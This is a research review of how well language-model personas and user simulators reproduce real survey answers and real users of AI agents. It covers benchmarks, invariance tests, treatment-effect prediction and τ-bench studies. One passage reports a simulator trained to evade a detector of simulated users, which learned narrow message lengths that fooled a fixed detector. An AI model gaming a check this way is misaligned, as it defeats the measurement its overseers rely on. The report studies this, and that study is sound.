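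The work performance questionnaire had a lower average, 0.83, but gave much stronger evidence, because shuffled data scored only 0.37 and all 30 models with a usable result beat chance. So the models reproduced some of the structure of human answers, but how much depended on the questionnaire.

### A benchmark that never reads the questions

To judge whether a language model adds anything, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared the models with a Gaussian copula, a statistical method for generating artificial data. The method uses real answers to measure how often people chose each answer to each item and how strongly the items correlate. To create a respondent, it draws 68 random numbers from bell curves, correlated as the items are, and turns each number into an answer. If 20% of people chose 1 on an item, the lowest 20% of draws for that item become 1s, and so on up the scale.

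The researchers rated each artificial sample from 0 to 1 on its similarity to the 263 employees. The score combines the spread of answers on each item, the pattern of correlations, alpha, the indirect effect described above, and differences between demographic groups. A copula, a formula that has no access to the meaning of the questions, scored 0.824 when fitted only to the 163 employees outside the test group. The best of the 47 text-generating models in the October audit, MiniMax M3, scored 0.813, and the typical one scored 0.695. The gap between MiniMax M3 and the copula is well within the margin of error.

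The comparison is unfair to the language models in one respect, because the copula learned from 163 people who had already answered the same 68 items, while the models had no human answers. Nobody can fit a copula to a question that no one has answered, and before a product launch there are usually no answers to use. The result is therefore a strong argument against language models where good human data exist, but a much weaker one where they don't.

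The overall score is also too coarse to distinguish the best models from people. When the researchers used only the 100 test employees as the standard, a second sample of 100 real employees scored 0.79 on average and the best model scored 0.84. Part of the score depends on indirect effects and demographic gaps, which can easily differ between two groups of 100 people.

Individual questionnaires were much easier to tell apart. In the first audit, a simple classifier distinguished simulated respondents from real ones almost perfectly for every model. For the typical model, it would pick out the simulated respondent from a random pair of one real and one simulated about 99% of the time. It could not distinguish the copula's respondents from real ones in this way.

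In eight of ten product lines, the newest model in the October audit scored lower than the newest one in the August audit. In five of the ten, the drop was larger than the noise. Claude Opus fell from 0.79 in version 4.7 to 0.74 in version 4.8 and 0.61 in version 5.5. GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest score of all 47 models, at 0.51.

Much of the drop for Claude Opus comes from the indirect effect, the noisiest part of the score. All the models also ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning, so the results may not hold for models that use more of it. Still, the newer models' answers varied less from person to person. Their typical spread was 46% of the human spread, compared with 56% for the older models. A team can't assume that a more capable model will make a better panel.

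### Models that output only probabilities

In autumn 2026 several companies released models that generate no text, which Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė call decision models. Given a description of a situation and a list of questions, they return a probability for every point on each scale. These models look ideal for surveys because they can't refuse or ramble. The researchers ran 14 of them on all 100 profiles for $1.27.

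Averaged over the 100 profiles, the decision models' probabilities were much closer than their rounded answers to the share of real employees choosing each answer. But when the researchers turned those probabilities into one fixed answer per item, 33 of the 47 text-generating models matched the human pattern of correlations between items better than any decision model did. The decision models' factor structures were also further from the human ones, with typical φ values between 0.39 and 0.79, compared with 0.82 for the typical text-generating model.

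Suppose two employees have identical profiles, but one welcomes change and the other hates it. Each answers consistently, which is why the items correlate in human data. A decision model returns the same probabilities for both employees. If the researcher draws an answer to each item at random from those probabilities, both simulated employees give a mix of enthusiastic and hostile answers, and the correlation disappears. With the decision model Jev 1.13, drawing answers at random instead of rounding raised the score for the spread of answers from 0.77 to 0.91 but lowered the score for correlations from 0.66 to 0.35.

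A text-generating model writes all 68 answers in one reply, so later answers can follow from earlier ones. It can make up an enthusiastic user and keep the answers consistent with that user, which preserves the correlations between answers but tends to make them too strong.

Most decision models also did worse on reversed statements. Real employees rated "I usually resist new ideas" 1.86 out of 5 on average, while Microsoft-Decision-1 rated it 3.86. The model seems to have rated most negative statements as if they were positive. Its answers would look reasonable on a questionnaire without reversed statements.

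One model, GPT-6 Luna, is available through two services, one that returns written answers and one that returns probabilities. Its correlation score was 0.57 with written answers and 0.34 with probabilities, and its acquiescence exceeded the human level by nearly three times as much with probabilities. The researchers couldn't confirm that both services run the same underlying model, and the prompts differed, so the output format may not be the only cause.

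### Do the scores mean the same thing?

Even if simulated and human answers have the same factors, their scores may not be comparable. Psychologists call the required property measurement invariance, and they usually test it between groups such as men and women or speakers of two languages. The test treats each answer as:

*answer = starting point + loading × trait + noise*

Configural invariance means the same items belong to the same factors in both groups. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, so a given difference in the trait moves each answer by the same amount in both groups. Scalar invariance requires equal starting points as well. Without it, averages can mislead, because personas that start half a point higher than people on every item will seem to trust an assistant more even when their trust is the same.

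Contreras describes an early test, from 2023, in which Dorner and colleagues gave a standard personality questionnaire to three models without personas. The models agreed with both positive and reversed items, by up to 1.5 scale points, and their answers did not fit the expected five factors, even on scales where alpha looked acceptable.

*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) reported a more encouraging result when it compared real and simulated answers to the AI Shame Scale. The comparison supported configural and metric invariance. Requiring equal item intercepts worsened a standard fit index by 0.011, just over the usual limit of 0.010, which the researchers accepted as approximate scalar invariance. One short scale is limited evidence for trusting simulated averages elsewhere, but it shows that simulated answers don't always fail such comparisons.

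Researchers often test invariance when they translate a questionnaire, and the first Lithuanian audit included a simple version of this test. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave the same personas the questionnaire in English, the average answer to an item moved by 0.26 points, about five times as much as when they repeated the Lithuanian version. The answers in the two languages still correlated at 0.89. No human group took both versions, so bilingual people might show some of the same shift.

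Invariance can also fail for a single item. For example, women might report crying more often than equally depressed men, and a scale that asks about crying would then overstate the difference in depression between the sexes. Test designers look for such items before they publish a scale, and simulated respondents would be an inexpensive way to find them. *Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas* tried this on a widely used depression scale, with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude playing men and women. The simulated answers contained gender differences of this kind, but in a different pattern from human data. A designer who relied on the personas could have removed sound questions and kept biased ones.

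## How well simulated answers predict real people's answers

A persona can give consistent answers in every format and still be wrong about the people it represents. Checking this requires answers from real people, and the result depends on what the researcher wants to predict, which could be the average answer in a population, each individual's answer, the differences between groups, or a treatment effect (how much answers change when people see a different version of something).

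A simulated panel can match real users on one measure and miss on another. Suppose half of a product's users are women and half are men. If 65% of the women and 55% of the men would trust a cautious reply about a medicine, the overall rate is 60%. In the simulated panel, every woman trusts the reply but only 20% of the men do. The panel's average is exactly right, but its gap between women and men is 80 points instead of 10. If each persona stands for a particular user, about 56% of the answers will match, fewer than the 60% that would match if every persona trusted the reply. None of these figures measures how much rewording the reply would raise trust.

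### Treatment effects

The most encouraging evidence concerns treatment effects. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments for *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, covering 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants in representative samples of Americans. They had GPT-4 simulate people's answers to the material in each experiment, then compared the average answers between conditions. The simulated effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, and GPT-4's predictions were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

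GPT-4 could have memorised some published results, but the correlation stayed high for experiments whose results were not public when its training data ended. The researchers later added 15 megastudies, very large experiments that each test many treatments. The correlations for these were lower, but similar to those of pooled expert forecasts.

These results may seem surprising after the large format effects in earlier sections. But subtracting one condition from another removes any bias that is the same in both. If *c*<sub>0</sub> and *c*<sub>1</sub> are the true averages for the old and new versions, and *f* is the format effect, then:

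*difference = (c<sub>1</sub> + f) − (c<sub>0</sub> + f) = c<sub>1</sub> − c<sub>0</sub>*

If 50% of people trust the old reply and 55% trust the new one, and the model's tendency to agree adds 15 points to both figures, the simulated figures will be 65% and 70%. Both are too high, but the five-point difference between them is correct.

This doesn't work when personas choose between two replies in one question, because the order gives one reply an advantage. The team would need to show each persona only one reply, or show the pair in both orders.

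A constant bias can also hide an effect by pushing answers toward the end of the scale, as in saturated models. For example, a new wording might raise trust from 50% to 60% among people. If the personas' bias in log odds is the same for both wordings, their trust might rise only from 95.3% to 96.8%.

Kutzner and colleagues discuss user drift, in which changing the treatment also changes the kind of person the model plays. For example, if one reply quotes medical statistics, the model might infer that the user has medical training. The two conditions then contain different simulated people, and their answers could differ even if the statistics have no effect on trust. Using the same persona in both conditions doesn't prevent this, because the model fills in whatever the persona leaves out.

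### Effects in the right order but the wrong size

A high correlation doesn't mean the effects are the right size. If every simulated effect were five times the real one, the correlation would still be 1. Kutzner and colleagues note that the simulations in the enlarged version of Hewitt and colleagues' research systematically overestimated effects.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, ran five published experiments on 1,052 Americans and on simulations of the same people, and found that the simulations greatly overestimated the effects. They measured effects with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two conditions' averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. When the model, Claude Opus 5.5, had only people's demographics, the simulated effects were typically 8.2 times too large. When it had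 a long interview and survey answers from each person, they were still 4.9 times too large. Part of the excess arises because the simulated people's answers vary too little, which makes the standard deviation too small. The simulated and real effects still had a correlation of 0.92, but five experiments are too few to put much weight on that figure.

A team that uses simulations to plan a human trial could recruit too few people if the simulated effects are inflated, because the number of participants needed is proportional to 1/*d*². To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of *d* = 0.2, the trial needs about 390 people in each condition. If the simulation inflated that effect 4.9 times, the team would calculate that it needed fewer than 20 per condition.

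Simulations can also produce effects that people don't show. One of the five experiments had almost no effect on the human participants (*d* = 0.04). Personas with only demographics showed a significant effect of 0.23, while personas based on survey answers showed a significant effect of 0.16 in the opposite direction.

It is also harder to predict whom a treatment will affect than whether it works on average. *The AI interviewer* describes a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. An interaction is an effect that depends on something else, as when a warning persuades older users but not younger ones.

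Training on earlier experiments may help. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, fine-tuned models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. For studies outside its training data, their best model's predictions matched the distribution of human answers 36% better.

### Individual people

Park and colleagues mainly aimed to predict individuals. An AI voice interviewer spent about two hours asking each participant about their life and views. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test, and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

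The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 different information about each person and counted how often it chose that person's answer to 150 survey questions. They withheld the answers it had to predict and removed questions that the interview closely duplicated.

| Source of the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
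| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best simulation matched people's answers 92% as often as people repeated their own, but giving everyone the most common answer scores 75% on the same measure. How far a simulation improves on that baseline is more informative. People repeated their own answers 20 percentage points more often than the most common answer matched them. Simulations using demographics gained one of those points, while those using both interview and survey answers gained about two-thirds of them.

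People's own consistency isn't a strict upper limit on a simulation's accuracy, either. If someone's answers vary at random, always predicting the more likely one will match their answers more often than they repeat them. For the same reason, a best guess matched individual retired nurses more often than a random draw did.

The interviews seem to help by giving the model relevant facts. They contained the answer to about one question in ten and evidence for inferring it in about four in ten. For example, someone who says they study full-time probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. Much shorter interviews might work nearly as well, since accuracy fell only to 67.1% when the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript.

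Giving the model interviews or survey answers didn't help it predict people's choices in the economic games. None of the simulations came closer to those choices than predicting the average choice for everyone. The correlation between simulated and real individual choices was 0.56 when the model was given demographics, and between 0.45 and 0.50 when it was given interviews or survey answers. The personas also too often chose whatever earned them the most.

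Kutzner and colleagues think researchers should pay more attention to this kind of failure, because companies and governments usually want to know what people will do. They describe simulated respondents whose belief in a claim almost perfectly predicted whether they would share it, but the link was only moderate in real people. They also expect personas to overestimate how many people will take up an offer, because models trained to be helpful have difficulty playing someone who doesn't understand the offer or know it exists.

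The results of the study by Park's team clearly favour detailed personas, which cost more to build. Each participant received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. Three members of the team founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, after they had designed the study, collected the data and done the first analyses.

### Demographic personas against simple statistics

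Most simulated panels use personas with only a few demographic details. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested whether these personas predict individuals' answers better than simple statistics do. The study used 10 questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B played about 100 real respondents per question. Each model either chose one answer or gave a probability for every answer.

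One baseline was a lookup table that returns the most common answer among people with the same demographics. Another was logistic regression, which estimates how each demographic detail changes the chance of each answer. Both were trained on a separate half of the human data.

No language model beat the strongest baseline in either survey. On the American questions, logistic regression was right 62.2% of the time, compared with 58.9% for both the lookup table and the best language model. On the World Values Survey, the lookup table was right 38.8% of the time and the best language model 27.7%.

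The comparison favours the baselines because, like the copula in the previous section, they learned from human answers to the same questions. On the American questions, the main problem is probably that demographics are weak predictors of a person's opinions. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a model on other participants' answers, and it also reached only 62.2% when given only demographics.

Lack of information can't explain the gap on the World Values Survey, since the models and the lookup table had the same demographic information, including the person's country. But many of the survey's questions use ten-point scales, where an exact match is a harsh test. On average, the best model's answers were off by 1.83 points and the lookup table's by 1.74, so the models were still worse, but by much less than when only exact matches counted.

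### Exaggerated differences between groups

Chen and colleagues then measured how much a persona's group determined its answers, using a statistic called eta squared:

*η² = variation between groups / (variation between groups + variation within groups)*

Group membership explains 0% of the variation in answers when all groups have the same average, and 100% when the groups differ but everyone within a group gives the same answer. Among real Americans, political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks, and the share of people with a great deal of confidence ranged only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories. Among the personas, political views explained up to 67% of the variation. A team that relied on the personas would have greatly overestimated the political divide in confidence in banks.

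The same thing happened when the researchers used the personas to choose which group a company should target. The models typically made the gap between the highest and lowest groups two to four times as large as it really was. When Sonnet gave single answers, it picked the wrong group as the highest in 50% of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones.

These figures probably overstate the problem, because the simulated gaps come from about 100 personas per question and the human gaps from the full surveys. If 100 people fall into seven groups that don't really differ, chance will make the groups seem to explain about 6% of the variation, and the highest and lowest groups can easily be 20 points apart. Even a perfect simulation of this size would have shown exaggerated gaps and sometimes have pointed to the wrong group.

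But chance can't explain an increase from 1.5% to 67%. It also can't explain the models' most extreme result on whether government should provide for people, where education groups differed by 74 points among the personas and by less than 5 among real people.

Saturation could explain part of the exaggeration. Suppose 40% of liberals and 60% of conservatives agree with a statement. A model that gives every persona its group's most likely answer will turn this 20-point gap into a 100-point gap, even if its estimates of both percentages are right. But the models also exaggerated group differences when they gave probabilities, so saturation is probably not the whole explanation.

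In larger samples, too, simulated respondents' attitudes are more closely tied to political ideology than real people's are. In Park and colleagues' data, the average strength of the correlation between attitudes and ideology was 0.26 for real people, 0.57 for personas with only demographics, and 0.38 for personas with interviews and survey answers. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, also found that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups.

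### Stable answers that follow a stereotype

A simulated answer can therefore reflect something other than the person's preference or the format of the question, namely the model's stereotype of people like them. The simple equation for a survey answer needs another term:

*answer = construct + stereotype error + format effect + noise*

The stereotype error is the difference between the views a model predicts from a person's description and the views that person holds. Suppose a model predicts that retired nurses want cautious advice, and the team simulates a retired nurse who prefers blunt advice. The persona may choose the cautious reply whichever reply comes first, rate caution highly on a questionnaire and praise it in free text. Counterbalancing the order won't remove the error. Comparing answers across formats won't reveal it either, because the same stereotype affects every answer.

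Simulated answers can be much more stable than accurate. When Chen and colleagues reversed the answer options on the American questions, about 90% of Sonnet's answers stayed the same, but only 56% of its answers in the original order matched the real person's. A team that checked only the effect of order would have overrated these personas.

Park and colleagues tested for stereotyping by checking whether a persona's answers were closer to the real person's or to those of a persona given only basic demographics and political views. Personas built from a paragraph people wrote about themselves agreed with the demographic persona 15.6 percentage points more often than with the person. Those built from interviews and survey answers agreed with the person 3.6 points more often than with the demographic persona. A self-description evidently doesn't overcome the stereotype if it leaves out what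 the question is about.

How much a stereotype matters depends on what the team wants to predict. If the stereotype causes the same error for both versions of a reply, the error cancels in the treatment effect. It can also cancel in a population average if the model simulates some groups as too trusting and others as too suspicious. But it will mislead a team that wants to know which users trust the assistant least.

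### Familiar questions and new ones

In Chen and colleagues' tests, the models did best at predicting population averages. When they gave probabilities for the American questions, their combined answers diverged from the human distribution by only 0.01 to 0.02 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). However, those questions covered subjects such as the death penalty and legal marijuana, which pollsters have asked about for decades, so the models may have learned the usual results from published polls.

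Models seem to do worse on less familiar questions. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, compared simulated answers with real polls. The study was done for Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in showing that simulations fail. A simulation called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Donald Trump's approval rating and within 1.8 points on which party people would support for Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. These figures compare the largest error with two of the best results, so the typical gap between familiar and less familiar questions is probably smaller.

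Pollsters and market researchers submitted questions in December 2025 for Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, and the company put them to 2,000 American adults. Simulated answers based on the same people's demographics failed to reproduce the human results on both political and non-political questions, so the contrast isn't simply between politics and other subjects.

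Accuracy also varies between groups. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, found that simulations of particular people estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Even a very good simulation would be more accurate for some groups than others, because some people's answers are harder to predict. In Park and colleagues' experiment, the most and least consistent ideological groups differed by 5.2 points in how well people's answers matched their own earlier ones.

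Product teams mostly ask about things that no poll has covered, such as an unreleased chatbot reply. A model's success at predicting presidential approval is therefore a poor guide to how well it will predict users' trust in that reply.

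## Trials that compare simulated and real users of AI assistants

Simulating an interactive user is harder than simulating a respondent, because every message the simulator writes affects what the assistant says next. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test of AI agents, used GPT-4 to play the customers of an online shop and an airline while another model acted as the customer service agent.

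Each of the 165 tasks begins with an instruction that only the simulator can see. In one, the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. She is also in debt, sad and very brief. The agent has the shop's rules and can look up and change orders, but it must find out what Davis wants by talking to her. The two models take turns until the simulator writes a stop signal. A program then checks whether the shop's database is in the one correct final state, with only the bottle returned, and whether the agent told Davis both amounts.

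Yao and colleagues ran each task several times, since a customer can make the same request in many ways. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but had only about a 25% chance of completing the same task on all eight attempts. Some of that inconsistency comes from the agent, whose replies also vary between attempts.

### What takes the place of question format

A conversation has no list of options to reverse, so the nearest equivalent to question format is the set-up of the simulation, which includes the simulator's instructions, the model that plays the user, and that model's habitual style. A team testing its agent would like the results not to depend on any of these. This is only an analogy to format effects in surveys, because swapping the model that plays the user has no human counterpart, and researchers can average over every order of a question's options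 but not over every possible user model.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate on the shop tasks was 67.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team that changed its user model between testing an old agent and a new one could mistake this nearly nine-point difference for progress.

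The choice of model to simulate the user matters less in some tests. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), where the agent can ask a simulated user for help during a task, the standard deviation across user models was 2.2 points on one measure of success and 1.4 on another, compared with about 4 points across the four models Seshadri and colleagues used. A simulator that only answers questions probably has fewer ways to affect the result than one that directs the whole conversation.

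Instructions can have a large effect too. Many τ-bench instructions describe a mood or manner, as Davis's does. In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that models often exaggerate these descriptions, some much more than others. When the instructions described the customer as extremely distraught, Llama 3 70B added stage directions about sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o wrote only that it was really upset. GPT-5 mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters with the descriptions and 514 without them.

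Removing the descriptions raised the agent's average success on the shop tasks from 61% to 68% but made almost no difference on the airline tasks. Exaggeration can't fully explain the improvement, because the largest gain, 16.7 points, came with GPT-4o as the customer, and its tone had hardly changed. Some of the deleted lines probably made the tasks harder in other ways, such as by telling the customer to keep insisting on a refund.

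Models playing users tend to write longer messages than real users in some settings and shorter ones in others. In *AutoSim* (2026), a model playing someone searching for information wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. In *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), real users in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, averaged 113 words per message, compared with 68 to 92 for prompted simulators, perhaps because real users paste in long texts. Telling every simulator to write less would therefore make message lengths more realistic in the first setting but less realistic in the second.

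### People and simulators on the same tasks

Seshadri and colleagues also had roughly 340 people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer. Each person chatted with the GPT-4o agent about four of 18 shop tasks, using instructions without names or moods. The researchers had chosen these 18 by running every shop task five times with GPT-4o as the customer and taking three tasks at each score from zero to five successes. Simulated success on the 18 tasks therefore averaged 50%.

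With American participants, the agent succeeded 45% of the time. This was only five points from its average with the simulator, but the gaps at some difficulty levels were larger and ran in both directions. On the hardest tasks, the agent had never succeeded with the simulator but succeeded with 31% of people. On moderate tasks, it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator but 39% with people. The average gap across the six levels, ignoring direction, was 15 points.

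The result for moderate tasks is the more convincing of the two. A task that the agent completes 30% of the time with a simulator has a 17% chance of failing five times in a row, so some of the "0%" tasks were probably easier than they looked, and simulated success on them would have risen if the researchers had run them again. The same problem affects the moderate tasks, but it is unlikely to explain a drop from 60% to 39%. With only three tasks at each level, either result could also depend on which tasks were chosen.

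The simulated results matched some groups better than others. The agent succeeded 51% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap from the simulated results was 11.7 points for the white speakers and 20.3 points for the Black speakers. Seshadri and colleagues compared every group with the same simulated customers, so the simulation could not show that the agent served some people worse.

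Among people aged 18 to 34, the gap was 18.9 points for both Indian participants and speakers of African American Vernacular English, the worst match of any group. It was 17.6 for Nigerians, 15.6 for Kenyans and 13.0 for speakers of Standard American English. Each of these groups had only about 40 people, so the order of India, Nigeria and Kenya could easily be due to chance.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 Americans carry out all 165 τ-bench tasks with a GPT-5.2 agent, three people to a task, and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. It looked better with most general-purpose models simulating the user than it did with people.

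Differences between the conversations may explain this. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. Of people's messages, 29% had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. In one task, a person returning an air purifier gave a name and postcode in fragments, couldn't identify the order, and took eight turns. GPT-4o wrote in full sentences and finished the same task in three turns. Simulators also tended to give more details at once and to suggest an alternative when the agent made a mistake, whereas a person might just repeat that the agent had the wrong reservation.

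In both experiments, though, the "real users" were paid participants acting out someone else's problem. A person who has bought a water bottle is less likely to get the details of the order wrong than a participant who read about it a minute earlier. Such mistakes may account for some of the gap between people and simulators.

### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combined their comparisons into one score from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index. It is the average of six parts. Four cover behaviour: communication style, how users give information, how they ask for clarification, and how they react to errors. For each measured behaviour, such as the percentage of polite messages, they compared the simulator's figure *m* with the human figure *h*:

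*score = 100 × 2 × min(m, h) / (m + h)*

GPT-4o's 49% and people's 15.3% give a politeness score of 48. The other two parts measure how closely the agent's success rates match those with people on tasks of similar difficulty, and how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's. These are some of the results:

| | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction to errors | Success match | Rating match | Index |
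|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and other people | 87 | 98 | 88 | 94 | 92 | 97 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 45 | 87 | 75 | 88 | 88 | 74 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47 | 77 | 73 | 88 | 83 | 72 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 32 | 84 | 75 | 72 | 90 | 74 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 31 | 51 | 57 | 80 | 86 | 67 | 62.0 |

DeepSeek V3.1 had the highest index of all 31 simulators. More capable models were better simulators within the GPT family, but not reliably in other families. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, slightly above the much more capable GPT-5.1.

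The overall index is less useful than its parts. GPT-4o wrote very differently from people, but on agent success it matched them almost as closely as separate groups of people matched each other. A team that only wants to know how often its agent succeeds might reasonably prefer GPT-4o to a simulator with a higher index. The formula also heavily penalises small differences in rare behaviours, since 1% against 0.5% scores 67, the same as 60% against 30%. The researchers counted many behaviours by matching words, so a customer who writes "instead" may count as changing strategy.

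### Learning from real conversations

Simulators can be hard to fix even when we know how they differ from people. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and push back after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for human users. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

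When Seshadri and colleagues told GPT-4o to be less polite, it matched Indian, Kenyan and African American Vernacular English speakers better, but Nigerians and Standard American English speakers worse. They also report that 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level. Many would have moved anyway, because a task with a true success rate of 50% gets a different score in a second set of five runs about three times out of four.

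Another option is to imitate real users. Zhu and colleagues built 7,275 user profiles from WildChat conversations. Each profile contains up to 15 instructions about how the person writes and, where possible, examples from that person's messages. For instance, an instruction to use filler words such as "hmm" comes with sentences in which the user did so. The examples are meant to keep the model from exaggerating a habit by showing how far to take it.

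The researchers then simulated 600 WildChat conversations and had GPT-4o judge whether the simulated user matched the real one in five respects, including writing style and pacing. The match rate rose from 24% without profiles to 45% with them. For writing style alone, it rose from 6% to 26%, so most simulated users still didn't match the real user's style.

In τ-bench, adding random profiles lowered the agent's average success by 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on shop tasks. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign of realistic difficulty, but they didn't have people do the tasks, so the lower figures could be further from the agent's success with real users. The changes also varied widely between user models. With gpt-oss-20b, success rose by 7.3 points on airline tasks and fell by 15.5 on shop tasks. The researchers say this model ignored the messages containing the profiles, so changes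 that large can evidently occur even when the profiles don't work as intended. WildChat's users are also a poor sample of most companies' customers, as about three quarters of those with a known or estimated age were under 25.

Researchers can also fine-tune a model on the user's side of real conversations. UserLM-8B was trained this way, and its low index shows the method's drawback. It sometimes took the wrong role and opened as a customer service agent. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, tried to fix this by also rewarding a simulator for conveying its whole task and for evading a detector of simulated users. They retrained the detector every 25 steps, because when they left it unchanged, the simulator learned a narrow range of message lengths that evaded that detector and little else.

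UserLM-2.0 is a user simulator whose developers counted a conversation as valid if it conveyed at least 80% of the task, ended properly, avoided basic faults such as copying out the simulator's instructions, and was judged human by at least one of three detectors. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations 46% of the time, compared with 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol prompted to play a user. Among real conversations, 80% were valid. GPT-5.6 Sol conveyed most of each task, but its messages rarely passed as human. UserLM-2.0 also revealed information at a more natural pace. People had conveyed 56% of their task by the end of their first message, while two other prompted models had conveyed 70% to 77%.

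The gap was much wider for complicated tasks. When the user had to convey seven pieces of information, only 13% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with 82% of real ones. A detector trained specifically on UserLM-2.0's conversations could still recognise nearly all of them.

Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, compared simulators with 483 of the human conversations from Zhou and colleagues' experiment. Ranking the simulators by how human they seemed gave a different order from ranking them by how well they reproduced the agent's successes and failures. A simulator can write like a real customer and still give up too early, or go along with mistakes that a customer would have noticed.

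### Training an assistant on simulated users

Simulated users can also change a product directly when a company trains an assistant on conversations with them. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of simulator matters. They trained copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulator. One simulator was an ordinary model told to role-play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat. Two judge models scored each conversation, and the assistants learned to raise those scores.

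The researchers then had 283 people write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with help from two assistants side by side, choosing the reply they preferred at each turn. The assistant trained with the role-player won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained original, which is no detectable improvement. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the original 58.1% of the time and the one trained with the role-player 57.3% of the time.

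A company that had tested the assistants only with the role-player would have missed this difference, as the judges' scores out of 100 show:

| Simulated user in the test | Original assistant | Trained with role-player | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

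The two trained assistants scored equally when the role-player acted as the user. With either fine-tuned simulator, the assistant that people preferred led by almost ten points. Neither assistant was trained with the second fine-tuned simulator, which was itself trained on later conversations with different assistants. Suh and colleagues therefore suggest testing across several simulators as an inexpensive substitute for testing with people.

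The table matches only part of the human result. In every row, the role-player's assistant scores at least 11 points above the original, but people had no preference between the two. Changing the simulated user can't correct a bias in the judges, and the assistants had learned to raise these same judges' scores.

Making the role-player more realistic helped somewhat. On a separate benchmark of real users' requests, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 64% of comparisons against the assistant trained with the basic role-player, and 58.5% against one trained with a role-player that had varied personas and real opening messages. A larger fine-tuned simulator produced a better assistant, but a larger role-player model brought no clear gain.

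Differences between the tasks probably explain why fine-tuning on WildChat worked so well here when UserLM-8B did so badly in τ-bench. Writing a blog post with a chatbot is close to what WildChat users were doing, and it rarely matters if the simulator strays from its goal. A τ-bench customer, however, has to give the right order number and stick to a list of conditions. Fine-tuning on real conversations is therefore most promising for products whose users resemble those in the data.

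### Ranking versions, finding bugs and estimating satisfaction

A simulator that raises every agent's success rate equally would still rank two versions correctly. The τ-bench comparisons don't show whether simulators raise rates equally, because both human experiments used a single agent. The best evidence on ranking comes from Suh and colleagues, who tested three assistants, and Kirk and colleagues, whose simulated participants ranked four assistants correctly overall. Both studies support using simulators to compare versions, but Suh and colleagues' results also show that the comparison is unreliable when a team has tuned one version on the same simulator.

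Simulators are more clearly useful for finding bugs. In one of Zhu and colleagues' conversations, a simulated customer with a terse profile asked the agent to cancel the reservations "as listed", and the agent cancelled four instead of two. A real customer could easily write that, so the fault is worth fixing.

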